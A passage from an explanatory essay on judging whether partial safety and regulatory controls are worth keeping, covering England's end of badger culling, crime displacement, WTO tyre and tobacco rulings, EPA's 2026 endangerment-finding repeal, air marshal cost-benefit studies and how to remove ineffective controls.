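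England has stopped culling badgers. The UK government (2026) reports that all 20 licences in the areas with the most TB and the areas bordering them expired in January 2026, and FarmingUK's *New bovine TB strategy adopted as 20,000 cattle slaughtered in a year* (2026) says that the remaining licences have since expired or been revoked. In November the government adopted a strategy to eradicate the disease by 2038. Defra's *Government bid to make England TB-free by 2038* (2026) lists plans for more blood testing, badger vaccination, and a cattle vaccine that the government hopes to introduce by 2030.

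Defra also reports that new breakdowns fell by a fifth over the past year. This is weak evidence on whether it was right to end culling, since the trial suggests that any benefits, and any harm from stopping, could take years to show. The National Farmers' Union still wants "very targeted wildlife control where needed", according to *Vet group backs bTB strategy amid badger divide* (Vet Times, 2026). If "targeted" means small culls around infected farms, the trial is a reason to worry, because a small cull has a long edge relative to its area, and ministers stopped reactive culling, which took this form.

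### When benefits spread

Evidence from policing suggests that targeting a problem in one place can also reduce it nearby. Police forces often send extra patrols to hot spots, the small number of places where crime is concentrated, and critics worry that offenders will move around the corner. *Hot Spots Policing of Small Geographic Areas Effects on Crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests of this kind of policing. Notable reductions in crime were reported in 62 of the tests, and nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer.

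In *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*, Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2006) studied prostitution and drug dealing in Jersey City and suggested why extra patrols may not just push crime into nearby streets. Moving took offenders effort and exposed them to new risks. Offenders also may not know exactly where the extra patrols end, so they may avoid nearby streets too.

However, small spillovers are hard to detect. Suppose a hot spot has 100 crimes a year, the surrounding streets have 400, and extra patrols cut crime in the hot spot by 20%, or 20 crimes. A 5% rise in the surrounding streets, also 20 crimes, would cancel the benefit, and a 5% fall would double it. But a change of 20 crimes in those streets is no more than the ordinary variation from year to year. A policy could therefore achieve nothing even though a study of one hot spot found "no significant displacement".

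A much larger experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) studied 1,919 streets in Bogotá, some of which the city randomly assigned to receive more police patrols, better municipal services or both. Their estimates suggest that crime, especially property crime, moved to nearby streets, though homicides and rapes may have fallen across the city. This pattern makes sense if a thief can steal from a shop on the next street instead, but someone who attacks a rival after an argument wants to hurt that particular person. Police should therefore check for displacement separately for each type of crime they hope to reduce.

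### Correcting one fault among several

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy. Correcting one of several distortions can therefore leave the economy as a whole worse off.

A monopoly that pollutes is a standard example. Suppose a monopoly can sell Q units of a product at a price of 100 − Q. Each unit costs 20 to make and does 40 worth of damage to other people. The best output for society is 40 units, where the price equals the full cost of 60. The monopoly also maximises its profit at 40 units, because selling more would lower the price too much. If a regulator breaks up the monopoly but does nothing about the pollution, competition pushes the price down to 20 and output up to 80 units,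 and the net benefit to society falls from 800 to zero. Without pollution, the same reform would have raised the net benefit from 2,400 to 3,200.

The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, so it is not an argument against partial controls in general. It applies when two faults have been offsetting each other. Suppose a factory's pressure gauge shows only 90% of the true pressure. The manual tells operators to fill a tank until the gauge reads 100, but they stop at 90. The true pressure is then 100, as the designers intended. Making operators follow the manual would raise it to about 111. Replacing the gauge as well would bring it back to 100, so the factory should replace the gauge before it enforces the manual, or do both at once.

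## Judging whether a contribution is large enough

Suppose the firm has subtracted the incidents that move to route B and found that control X prevents 90 of its 1,000 incidents a year. Someone still has to decide whether 9% is enough. Laws and policies often express the standard in words such as "material" or "negligible", without specifying an amount or what to measure it against. Governments have argued over these words in disputes about old tyres, cigarette packets and vehicle exhaust, which depended heavily on whether a partial control did enough good.

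### Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres

*Brazil* (2007), a ruling by the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), is a useful guide to how judges decide whether a contribution is large enough. Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are used tyres with a new tread, because they soon become waste, and piles of waste tyres can catch fire and breed mosquitoes that spread dengue and malaria. The European Communities challenged the ban under WTO rules, which generally prohibit import bans but make an exception for measures "necessary" to protect health. A panel found the ban necessary, and the European Communities appealed to the Appellate Body.

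The Appellate Body had said in a previous case that "necessary" covers a range of meanings, from "making a contribution to" to "indispensable", and that a necessary measure has to be much closer to "indispensable". A measure can therefore be necessary in trade law without passing the necessity test described earlier. Judges weigh the measure's contribution against the importance of its aim and the harm it does to trade, then compare it with less restrictive alternatives.

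A ban restricts trade as much as any measure can. The Appellate Body thought it would be difficult to find such a severe measure necessary unless it was apt to make a "material contribution" to its objective, though it set no numerical threshold for "material". Brazil had suggested that a marginal contribution was enough, because its aim was to reduce the risk as far as possible. The Appellate Body was right to reject this, since otherwise a government could justify almost any restriction by choosing an ambitious enough aim.

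A government can show a material contribution with data on what the measure has done so far, with quantitative projections, or with qualitative reasoning from hypotheses that it has tested and supported with evidence. The Appellate Body allowed projections and qualitative reasoning because some measures, such as those against climate change, take years to have an effect. It also recognised that the short-term contribution of one measure can be hard to isolate when several measures address the same problem.

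The panel had used qualitative reasoning. It expected drivers who could no longer buy imported retreads to buy either new tyres, which last longer, or retreads made in Brazil, which reuse tyres that would otherwise be waste. It checked that Brazil could retread its own tyres and was retreading at least some of them. It concluded that the import ban could reduce the number of waste tyres, and so the risk of disease and fire.

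The European Communities objected that the panel had shown only what the ban might do, and had never estimated how many waste tyres it prevented. Without an estimate, they argued, nobody could weigh the ban's contribution against the harm to trade. The Appellate Body replied that its earlier rulings allowed a health risk to be assessed qualitatively, and that the same reasoning applied to a measure's contribution. It accepted that estimates would have been "very useful" but held that the panel could reasonably conclude there would be fewer waste tyres with the ban than without it.

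The reply shows that the law did not require a number, but the objection is still a good one about measurement. "Material" describes the size of an effect, and "fewer waste tyres" gives only its direction. Suppose the ban keeps out 100 retreads, and a new tyre lasts 25% longer than a retread. The reduction in waste then depends on what replaces the retreads.

| What drivers use instead | Fewer waste tyres |
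|---|---|
| Retreads made in Brazil from Brazilian tyres | 100 |
| New tyres that nobody later retreads | 20 |
| Retreads made in Brazil from imported used tyres | 0 |

In the first case, 100 Brazilian tyres go back on the road instead of becoming waste. In the second, 80 new tyres are used in place of 100 retreads. In the third, the imported used tyres eventually become waste in Brazil, just as the imported retreads would have. Evidence that some Brazilian tyres were being retreaded shows the reduction was above zero, but it could have been close to zero or close to 100.

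The third case was a real concern. Brazil also banned imports of used tyres, but its courts had granted injunctions that let some retreaders import them anyway. The panel found that these imports were significantly undermining the aim of the ban, but it assessed the ban's contribution as if used tyres were kept out and dealt with the injunctions under a separate rule against discrimination. An evaluator measuring what the ban achieved would have to include the imports, though separating the two questions may be reasonable in a legal judgment.

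Brazil lost the appeal in part because of the separate rule against discrimination. It had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc from the ban, and the panel had excused this because few tyres came in that way. The Appellate Body reversed the panel because the exemption worked against the ban's health objective "to however small a degree". The Appellate Body had required the ban to make a material contribution, but it did not require the exemption to do material harm. These standards are consistent because the rule against discrimination is mainly about a government's reasons for treating countries differently.

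### Parts of one policy as alternatives to each other

The European Communities also argued that Brazil could have used less restrictive measures, such as encouraging more retreading at home, enforcing the ban on used tyres better, or improving its collection scheme. That scheme required makers and importers of new tyres to dispose of five waste tyres for every four new ones. The Appellate Body replied that all of these measures were already parts of Brazil's strategy, and that substituting one for another would weaken the strategy by reducing both the "synergies" between its parts and its total effect.

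The two import bans do support each other in this way. If Brazil banned only imports of used tyres, drivers could still buy foreign retreads. If it banned only imports of retreads, Brazilian retreaders could use imported used tyres, as in the last row of the table. The bans therefore resemble the firm's alarm and responder, and neither is a substitute for the other.

However, not all parts of a policy have synergies. X and Z, which overlap on route A, prevent 240 and 150 incidents separately but only 270 together, so dropping either one would add fewer incidents than its separate effect suggests. Expanding a measure that a government already uses can also be a real alternative. If X covers half of route A, extending it to the other half would prevent another 120 incidents, and the firm should compare this with the 150 that adding Y would prevent. The European Communities' call for better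 enforcement was a proposal of this kind. To reject it on the evidence, Brazil would have had to show that better enforcement was impractical or would prevent fewer waste tyres than the import ban.

### Plain packaging in Australia

In December 2012 Australia began requiring tobacco companies to sell cigarettes in drab, uniform packs without logos. Several tobacco-producing countries challenged the law at the WTO in *Australia – Tobacco Plain Packaging*. A panel ruled for Australia in 2018, and the Appellate Body upheld the outcome in 2020.

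Unlike in the tyre case, both sides submitted statistical models of the measure's effect. Smoking had been falling for years and tobacco taxes were rising, so the models had to estimate how much people would have smoked without the new packs. The complaining countries' experts found no detectable effect from plain packaging, while Australia's experts found that the packaging changes had reduced smoking. The panel preferred Australia's case, partly because it saw two statistical problems in the complainants' models. One was non-stationarity, where figures drift over time and can appear related when they are not. The other was multicollinearity, where several explanatory factors move together and a model cannot separate their effects.

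The Appellate Body found that the panel had acted unfairly by relying on these criticisms without giving the parties a proper chance to respond. It upheld the result because the errors affected only part of the evidence. The panel had also relied on surveys carried out after the change, and on research into how packs affect the appeal of cigarettes and how much attention people pay to health warnings. This other evidence was enough to support the finding that plain packaging helped reduce smoking, although it left the size of the effect less certain.

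Australia's 2016 post-implementation review attributed a fall of 0.55 percentage points in smoking prevalence to the packaging changes. This was part of a total fall of 2.2 points, from an average of 19.4% before the change to 17.2% after it. But larger health warnings were introduced at the same time as plain packs, covering 75% of the front of a pack instead of 30%, so the 0.55 points is an estimate for both measures together. If the larger warnings did not increase smoking, plain packaging added at most 0.55 points to their effect. The real figure could be much lower, and comparing national smoking rates before and after the change cannot separate the two effects.

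The same estimate can also sound large or small depending on how it is expressed. It is a quarter of the fall in smoking, about 3% of the smokers Australia would otherwise have had, or 5,500 fewer smokers for every million people.

### The US repeal of the endangerment finding

The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for new vehicles if their emissions cause or contribute to air pollution that may endanger health or welfare. In 2009 EPA found that greenhouse gases were this kind of pollution and that vehicles contributed to it, and estimated that US vehicles produced 4.3% of global greenhouse gas emissions each year. The finding became the legal basis for a series of greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. In February 2026 EPA repealed the finding and all of those standards.

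EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives two grounds that don't depend on how much the standards achieve. The first is that "air pollution" in this part of the Act means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, which excludes global climate change. EPA also says it should not have made the finding separately from the standards, or judged the danger separately from the vehicles' contribution to it. The second is the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorise an agency to decide matters of great economic and political importance. EPA had also proposed to challenge the climate science behind the 2009 finding, but left this out of the final rule.

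The third ground, futility, is an argument about marginal contribution. EPA used climate models to compare a projected future with one in which all US road vehicles, old and new, stop emitting greenhouse gases. It then halved the effects to illustrate what emission standards might achieve, because its 2024 standards were expected to cut emissions from new vehicles by roughly half compared with the previous standards.

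| | Projected rise after 2027 | Prevented by ending US vehicle emissions | Prevented by halving them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature by 2050 | 0.53 °C | 0.013 °C | 0.007 °C |
| Temperature by 2100 | 1.28 °C | 0.037 °C | 0.019 °C |
| Sea level by 2050 | 12.4 cm | 0.09 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Sea level by 2100 | 69.5 cm | 1.4 cm | 0.7 cm |

(EPA's summary gives 0.005 cm instead of 0.05 cm for the third row, which appears to be a misprint.)

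EPA calls all of these effects de minimis, meaning too small for the law to take into account. It uses this conclusion as further evidence that Congress did not intend the Act to cover climate change. EPA argues that if removing a source's emissions would not materially reduce the danger, those emissions do not "contribute" to it. This is a but-for test with a minimum size added. EPA also uses the conclusion as a separate reason to repeal the standards, arguing that it would be unreasonable to impose very large costs for no material benefit. Since EPA presents its grounds as independent, a court could uphold the repeal without deciding whether the effect is large enough.

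This resembles the ceiling calculation described earlier. The scenario that ends all vehicle emissions gives the most that any vehicle standard could achieve, and the one that halves them is a rough allowance for what standards achieve in practice. EPA says that the figures for ending all emissions greatly overstate the effect of standards, because standards apply only to new vehicles and replacing the existing ones generally takes more than 20 years. It thinks that even the figures for halving emissions are probably too high, because technical and legal constraints would keep standards from cutting emissions that much. However, the 50% comes from comparing the 2024 standards with earlier ones that EPA has now also repealed, so it may leave out part of what the whole programme prevents. The model also excludes emissions from refineries and power generation, which would change if people drove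 different vehicles.

EPA's criticism of its own earlier work is fair. In 2009 it declined to show that standards would prevent a substantial part of the danger, because that would have meant predicting the results of rules it had not yet written. It now says it never properly returned to the question and instead reported how many tonnes of emissions each rule would prevent. Tonnes of emissions are an intermediate outcome, and the law concerns health and welfare. But temperature and sea level, which EPA calls "imperfect proxies", are intermediate outcomes too, and EPA does not estimate how many deaths or how much damage the standards would prevent.

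EPA's argument from measurement is weaker. EPA points out that 0.037 °C is less than the uncertainty in a year's global temperature, about 0.05 °C either way, and about a quarter of the variation between 2016 and 2025. This shows that nobody could detect the effect in the temperature record, but not that the effect is harmless. Similarly, a firm with 10 incidents a year could not detect a control that prevented 12% of them. Temperature also varies around an average, and a small permanent rise in that average affects every later year, including the hottest.

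### The challengers' replies and the state of the case

Opponents of the repeal rely on *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the 2007 case in which the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases can be air pollutants under the Act. EPA had argued that Massachusetts could not sue over the agency's refusal to regulate emissions from US vehicles because those emissions contributed too little to climate change. The Court rejected this argument, saying that agencies do not usually solve massive problems all at once and that a reduction in US emissions would slow the growth of global emissions whatever other countries did. It added that accepting EPA's argument would prevent most challenges to regulation, because most regulations are small steps.

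This is a strong answer to the claim that a partial control is worthless because most of the problem would remain. But the Court was deciding whether Massachusetts had the right to sue, for which a small reduction in risk was enough. It did not decide how large an effect EPA must expect before the Act requires it to set standards. EPA says its futility argument differs in kind from the policy arguments in the 2007 case, which were about whether regulating vehicles was a cost-effective or efficient response. The arguments are more alike than EPA suggests, since both depend on how little regulating one country's vehicles can achieve.

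The challengers also attack the modelling. Earthjustice's *Petition for Reconsideration*, which health and environmental groups sent to EPA in April 2026, calls the new technical analyses "Fatally Flawed". Earthjustice's *Health, Environmental Groups Ask EPA to Reconsider Flawed, Unlawful Decision* says the petition includes its own analysis showing that vehicle pollution is substantial and that reducing it has "enormous benefits". This claim is about the absolute amount of harm, so both it and EPA's temperature figures could be correct.

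Another complaint is about procedure. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports that the groups and 24 state attorneys general asked EPA to reconsider because it did the analyses after public comment closed. According to NRDC's *EPA Must Reconsider Flawed, Unlawful Decision to Repeal the Endangerment Finding*, the original proposal relied on a report that a federal court has since ruled was illegally created. EPA says the final rule does not rely on this report, and that commenters submitted modelling with broadly similar temperature results. If the results are similar, the main disagreement is about how to judge a change of a few hundredths of a degree.

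The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026, and the case is before the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) counts 24 states, 10 cities and five counties among the parties to the challenge led by state attorneys general. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, a blog post that supports the repeal, reports that on 29 July many of the challengers asked the court to put the case on hold for 30 days so that EPA could redo the futility analysis. Most recently, on 5 October, the court refused a request by young plaintiffs to suspend the repeal while they pursue their challenge, so the repeal remains in force (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*).

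### A percentage of what?

EPA says the effects of halving vehicle emissions are all one percent or less of the total projected change. Whether this is right depends on what each effect is divided by. The table uses EPA's figures for 2100.

| Denominator | Share of temperature change prevented | Share of sea-level change prevented |
|---|---|---|
| All change since 1850–1900 (2.66 °C, 94.3 cm) | 0.7% | 0.7% |
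| All change after 2027 (1.28 °C, 69.5 cm) | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Change after 2027 due to US vehicles (0.037 °C, 1.4 cm) | 50% | 50% |

The first row includes warming that had already happened by 2027, which no future standard could have prevented, so the second row is better for judging a decision made now. The temperature effect in the second row is above one percent, which matters because EPA cites court decisions that treated effects of about one percent as de minimis. The third row measures how well the standards work on the source they regulate. Like the supplier's percentage for route A, it doesn't show how much that source contributes to the total risk.

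A threshold also loses its meaning when someone applies it to a different denominator. One of EPA's examples is a rule that did not require further cuts from US states responsible for less than 1% of another state's pollution. That threshold applies to a source's share of the pollution before any new control. The closest figure for US vehicles is their share of the projected rise in carbon dioxide concentrations, which EPA puts at 5% by 2050 and 7% by 2100. By that measure, vehicles are well above the threshold. Another of EPA's examples, a trademark case in which 2% of consumers were confused, uses a percentage of consumers rather than of pollution.

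For most decisions, the amount of harm prevented is more useful than any of these percentages. Suppose, for illustration, that warming after 2027 would cause 100,000 deaths a year by 2100, in proportion to the rise in temperature. A control that prevented 1.5% of the rise would save about 1,500 lives a year. A control that prevented 90% of the deaths from a hazard that kills 100 people a year would save 90. The first control saves more than 16 times as many lives, but it would fail a one percent test if the denominator were slightly larger, while the second would pass almost any percentage test.

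The share of harm prevented can also differ from the share of warming prevented. If harm rose with the square of the warming since the nineteenth century, a 0.7% cut in that warming would reduce harm by about 1.4%. But even a large absolute effect doesn't by itself justify a control, because the control may cost more than the harm it prevents. EPA argues that the standards cost too much for what they achieve, so it needs to estimate the harm they prevent, not just the percentage of global warming.

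### When a threshold rejects every part of a package

A minimum size can save effort. If an estimate could easily be wrong by 20 incidents, the firm has little reason to argue about a control that appears to prevent two. But if the firm applies the same minimum to each control separately, such as preventing at least 50 incidents a year (5% of the total), it could reject a package of controls that works.

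| Package | Each part alone | Each part with the others in place | All parts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, treated as ten separate controls at ten sites | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| The alarm and the responder | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Two overlapping inspections | 100 | 20 | 120 |

Every package prevents more than 50 incidents. X would pass as a single control, but if the firm treats it as ten controls, each one fails. The alarm and the responder fail if the firm tests each alone, and the inspections fail if the firm tests each with the other in place.

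The ten sites most resemble the greenhouse gas problem. If 200 sources each caused 0.5% of the harm, a one percent threshold would exempt all of them. In 2009 EPA argued that every contributor must "do their part" to avoid this. The case for a control doesn't depend on that obligation. In EPA's model, the 0.037 °C effect of ending US vehicle emissions assumes that other emissions follow their projected path, so it doesn't require other countries to act. The reductions add up even if no single one is noticeable, as with Parfit's pints of water.

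The result also depends on how regulators group the sources. Standards for heavy trucks would have a smaller effect than standards for all vehicles, which would have a smaller effect than a policy that also covers power stations. A regulator could make almost any measure pass or fail by choosing a larger or smaller group, so the grouping should follow the decision that someone actually has to make. If the firm will install X at either all ten sites or none, the relevant figure is 120.

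In the tyre case, the Appellate Body considered the ban as a "key element" of a wider strategy. This approach avoids rejecting controls that depend on each other, but it can also justify keeping a control that adds nothing. If the firm put up a useless safety poster next to the alarm and called all three measures a strategy, the package would still prevent 80 incidents. The firm can discover that the poster adds nothing by comparing the package with and without it. If the firm drops one of the two inspections, it should measure again before dropping the other.

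## Deciding whether to keep, extend or drop the control

To decide whether to keep, extend or drop X, the firm has to compare the harm X prevents with its cost and with the best other use of the money. A minimum effect, such as 50 incidents prevented a year, doesn't account for what a control costs.

### Average and marginal cost

Suppose X costs $600,000 a year on the half of route A that it now covers, and each incident costs the firm $12,000. After accounting for displacement, X prevents 90 incidents a year. The rest of route A consists of small, scattered sites, where X would cost twice as much and prevent another 90.

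| | Cost a year | Incidents prevented | Cost per incident prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| X as it is now | $600,000 | 90 | $6,667 |
| The extension | $1,200,000 | 90 | $13,333 |
| X on all of route A | $1,800,000 | 180 | $10,000 |

The firm should keep X where it is but not extend it, because the extension would cost $1.2 million and prevent $1.08 million of harm. A manager who looked only at the average in the last row would extend X and lose the firm $120,000 a year.

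When the firm considers dropping X, it should count only the costs that would stop. If $200,000 of the $600,000 is a lease that the firm can't cancel, dropping X frees $400,000. The firm should switch to something else only if it could prevent more than 90 similar incidents with that $400,000.

### Cockpit doors and air marshals

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government and airlines spent heavily to stop anyone else from hijacking an airliner and crashing it into a building. *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (Stewart and Mueller, 2008) compared two of the new measures: hardened cockpit doors and a much larger force of air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some passenger flights.

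They assumed that without the new security there would be one such attack every ten years, or an average of 300 deaths a year. They also assumed that security before boarding removes half of this risk, and divided the other half equally among three measures on board: the doors, the marshals, and resistance by crew and passengers. That gave each measure 16.67%, but they reduced the marshals' figure to 1.67% because marshals were on 10% of flights at most.

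| | Cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved a year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost a year | $40 million | $900 million |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

Stewart and Mueller assume that regulators normally accept a cost of at most $1 million to $10 million per life saved. By that standard, the doors are well worth their cost, while the marshals are far too expensive.

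The baseline of 300 deaths a year is the weakest input, since it comes from a single event. If such an attack would happen only once a century, the doors would cost $8 million per life saved, which is still acceptable, and the marshals would cost $1.8 billion. The marshals would cost $10 million per life saved only if the baseline were 5,400 deaths a year, or nearly two attacks on the scale of 2001.

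The equal division is a rule for sharing credit that no evidence supports, but it makes little difference to the conclusions. The doors would cost less than $10 million per life saved as long as they removed at least 1.33% of the risk. Unless marshals also deter attacks on other flights, those on 10% of flights could remove at most 10% of the risk, even if they stopped every hijacking on their flights and no other measure worked. That would save 30 lives a year at $30 million each.

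Putting air marshals on more flights would not necessarily lower the cost per life saved, because doubling the number of flights covered would roughly double the cost. Stewart and Mueller calculate that the cost per life saved would halve if marshals were on 20% of flights, which is correct if the $900 million already pays for that coverage.

Stewart and Mueller suggest smoke alarms as a better use of the money, which they say save a life for $200,000. Earlier in the same report, however, they give $200,000 as the cost per *year* of life saved. If each person rescued lives another 40 years, saving a life costs $8 million. Smoke alarms would still be about 22 times as cost-effective as air marshals, but even working alarms in every home would save only an estimated 890 lives a year.

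### Break-even analysis

When nobody knows how well a control works, an evaluator can instead calculate how well it would have to work to be worth its cost:

smallest contribution worth paying for = cost of the control ÷ cost of one incident

This is called break-even analysis. The US Office of Management and Budget recommends it for rules whose benefits are hard to value. Analysts following its guidance, reprinted in the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), ask how small "the value of the non-quantified benefits" could be before a rule yields no net benefit.

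The small firm with 10 incidents a year would need two centuries to run its own trial of X, so break-even analysis would help it decide. If X costs the firm $6,000 a year and an incident costs $12,000, X has to prevent one incident every two years, or 5% of the total. Good evidence from larger firms that X prevents about 12% of incidents would justify buying it. If X costs $48,000 a year, it has to prevent four incidents a year. Only three a year arise on route A, so the firm can reject X without any evidence on how well it works.

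In less clear cases, someone still has to judge whether the control is likely to reach the break-even point. A low break-even point is not evidence that it will. Farrow and Shapiro (2009), in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, examine the hidden assumptions in the break-even analyses that the US Department of Homeland Security uses. In any break-even analysis, a control can pass and still be a worse buy than an alternative.

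### What air marshals add to the other layers

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, replaced the equal shares with a model of how much each measure adds to the others. In the model, 11 layers of security before boarding stop 69 of every 100 attempted hijackings. Passengers, crew and other officers on board stop a few more. About 27 hijackers reach the cockpit door, which stops three-quarters of them, leaving between six and seven successful attacks. Marshals on 10% of flights would stop a tenth of these, or about 0.7 of an attack per 100 attempts.

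They then calculated how often hijackers would have to attempt an attack for each of three measures to break even, if a successful attack costs $50 billion. The table shows the effect of adding each measure alone to the other layers.

| Measure | Extra attacks stopped per 100 attempts | Cost a year | Attempts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second barrier, for when the cockpit door is open | 5 | $13.5 million | One every 200 years |
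| Armed pilots | 2 | $22 million | One every 50 years |
| Air marshals | 1 | $1.2 billion | 2.4 a year |

The 1 in the last row is rounded up, which favours the marshals. Without rounding, they would need more than three attempts a year.

Stewart and Mueller call the events in the last column "otherwise successful" attacks, which readers could easily take to mean attacks that would get past every layer except the marshals. The calculation works only if they are attacks that would succeed with no security at all. Marshals stop a tenth of the attacks that get past every other layer, so they would need only one such attack every four years to break even. They still look like poor value, because no terrorist has successfully attacked a US airliner since 2001 (Stewart and Mueller, 2018, *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*), and marshals can't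 explain much of that record if they stop only one in ten.

The 2013 study also considered keeping a quarter of the marshals, installing the second barriers and doubling the number of armed pilots. Keeping the other three-quarters of the marshals on top of these changes would cost $900 million a year and stop only about 0.06 more attacks per 100 attempts. A million dollars spent on them would buy about an eighth as much protection as the average million spent on marshals without the changes.

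The 2018 study found a similar pattern for bombs. The existing layers stop about 93% of attempts to bring down an airliner with a bomb carried by a passenger. Copying Israel's methods might raise this to 97–98%, but would require US spending on aviation security to rise from about $10 billion a year to $100 billion.

Stewart and Mueller report a benefit of two cents per dollar for the marshals' effect on bombings. They compare this benefit with only a tenth of the service's cost, because they assign the rest to preventing hijackings and to deterrence. Someone deciding whether to abolish the service can compare its total benefit with everything that abolition would save, without dividing the cost by purpose.

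### Deterrence and other objections

These models mostly count attacks that marshals stop, but marshals may also discourage people from trying. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the service, told auditors that deterrence was one of its main contributions. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that TSA had no data on whether marshals deterred anyone. Police Magazine's *Fly the Deadly Skies* (2015) complains that critics judge marshals by their arrests. The complaint is fair, because a service that deterred every hijacker would make no arrests for terrorism. But a lack of arrests isn't evidence of deterrence, since a service that deterred nobody might also make none.

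Stewart and Mueller reply that marshals are on too few flights to deter much, but hijackers don't know which flights have marshals and may overestimate how many do. Break-even analysis gives a better answer. At $1.2 billion a year, marshals have to stop or deter one $50 billion attack about every 42 years. Without marshals, if hijackers made one attempt every ten years and about 7% got past the other layers, one attack would succeed about every 150 years. Even perfect deterrence would then not justify the cost. It could if hijackers would otherwise make an attempt about every three years, or if an attack cost almost $200 billion, the 2013 study's upper estimate for all the attacks of 2001 together.

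Another objection is that attackers adapt, or that layers depend on each other. For example, passengers who think there is a marshal on board may be slower to fight back. Stewart and Mueller answer that the total protection changes little. If a bomber evaded the intelligence services, the police and the no-fly list by duping someone else into carrying the bomb, the layers would still stop 88.6% of attempts, down from 93.1%. But the chance of success would rise from 6.9% to 11.4%, so each remaining layer would prevent about two-thirds more successful attacks than before. That increase isn't enough to justify a measure that returns two cents per dollar, but it could change the decision in a closer case.

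TSA has since studied how attackers respond to security measures, including marshals. GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2024) reports that the studies informed TSA's decisions, but gives no estimate of how many attacks marshals deter. The service received $735 million in 2023 and requested $843 million for 2025.

### Why ineffective controls persist

Rae, Provan and colleagues coined the term "safety clutter" in 2018 for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make work safer. *What is safety clutter?*, the notes to a podcast by the same researchers, lists duplication, over-generalised rules and symbolic activities as types of clutter. It also gives contribution, confidence and consensus as criteria for recognising clutter. Confidence and consensus help to find candidates for removal, but they are matters of opinion and can be misplaced, as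 doctors' confidence in the drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats was.

Clutter builds up because adding a control is easier than removing one. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, an article from a safety-software company, quotes researchers who say that none of the organisations they studied demanded evidence before adding an activity. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) says that construction firms respond to a serious accident with blanket rules that also cover work where the risk doesn't exist.

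Chance can make these rules look effective. Suppose the small firm has 16 incidents in an unlucky year and responds with a new rule. The next year it will probably have about 10, its usual number, even if the rule does nothing. Managers who compare the two years will credit the rule with preventing six incidents.

Removing a control also exposes a manager to blame. If an accident follows, people will link it to the removal whether or not the control would have helped, and few will thank the manager for the money saved. In counterterrorism, according to a Cato Institute analysis, officials seem too afraid of how people will react if they relax measures that aren't worth their cost. Some controls may also serve other purposes. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, argue that safety activities are primarily a performance, and that preventing injuries is only part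 of their purpose. If a weekly safety meeting prevents no injuries but reassures a client, the firm may have a reason to keep it, but it should count the meeting as a cost of keeping the client.

### Removing a control safely

Before removing a control, the firm should check whether it is a backup, which helps only when something else fails. In the earlier reactor example, a plant that removed its backup pump would still have a 97% chance of going two years without an accident, although its risk would have nearly tripled. The second barrier on an aircraft is similar, because it matters only while the cockpit door is open. For such controls, the firm should calculate the risk without the backup, as engineers do for risk achievement worth, or test the backup in a drill with the main control switched off.

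If the control isn't a backup and the incidents are minor, the firm can remove it in stages. Suppose a monthly inspection on route C costs $720,000 a year, and the firm records 200 incidents a year there with the inspection in place. At $12,000 per incident, the inspection has to prevent 60 incidents a year to break even. The firm stops inspecting a random half of the sites. If the inspection has no effect, each half should have about 100 incidents a year. If it just breaks even, the half without inspections should have about 130. The firm needs about two years to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, according to the formula for the length of a trial.

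The firm should decide in advance which results would lead it to keep or drop the inspection. It could drop the inspection if the 95% confidence interval for its yearly effect is wholly below 60 incidents, and keep it if the interval is wholly above 60. If the inspection does nothing, the interval after two years will run from roughly −39 to 39, which is low enough to drop it. If the interval includes 60, the firm can use its best estimate, since a wrong decision costs little when the true effect is close to break-even.

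The trial also needs a stopping rule in case the inspection prevents many incidents. The firm could review the counts every quarter and restore the inspection if the gap between the two halves exceeds three times the square root of all incidents so far. With about 100 incidents in total after six months, the threshold would be 30 more incidents at the sites without inspections. If the inspection does nothing, the rule has only about a 1% chance of ending the trial by mistake. If the inspection prevents 150 incidents a year, the rule will probably end the trial within nine months. The firm has to keep enough trained inspectors to restart inspections quickly.

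The rule should also cover a single serious accident at a site without inspections, because managers will be under pressure to end the trial at once. The firm can agree beforehand to pause the trial and find out whether an inspection would have caught the fault. If an inspection would have missed it, the accident is no reason to bring inspections back.
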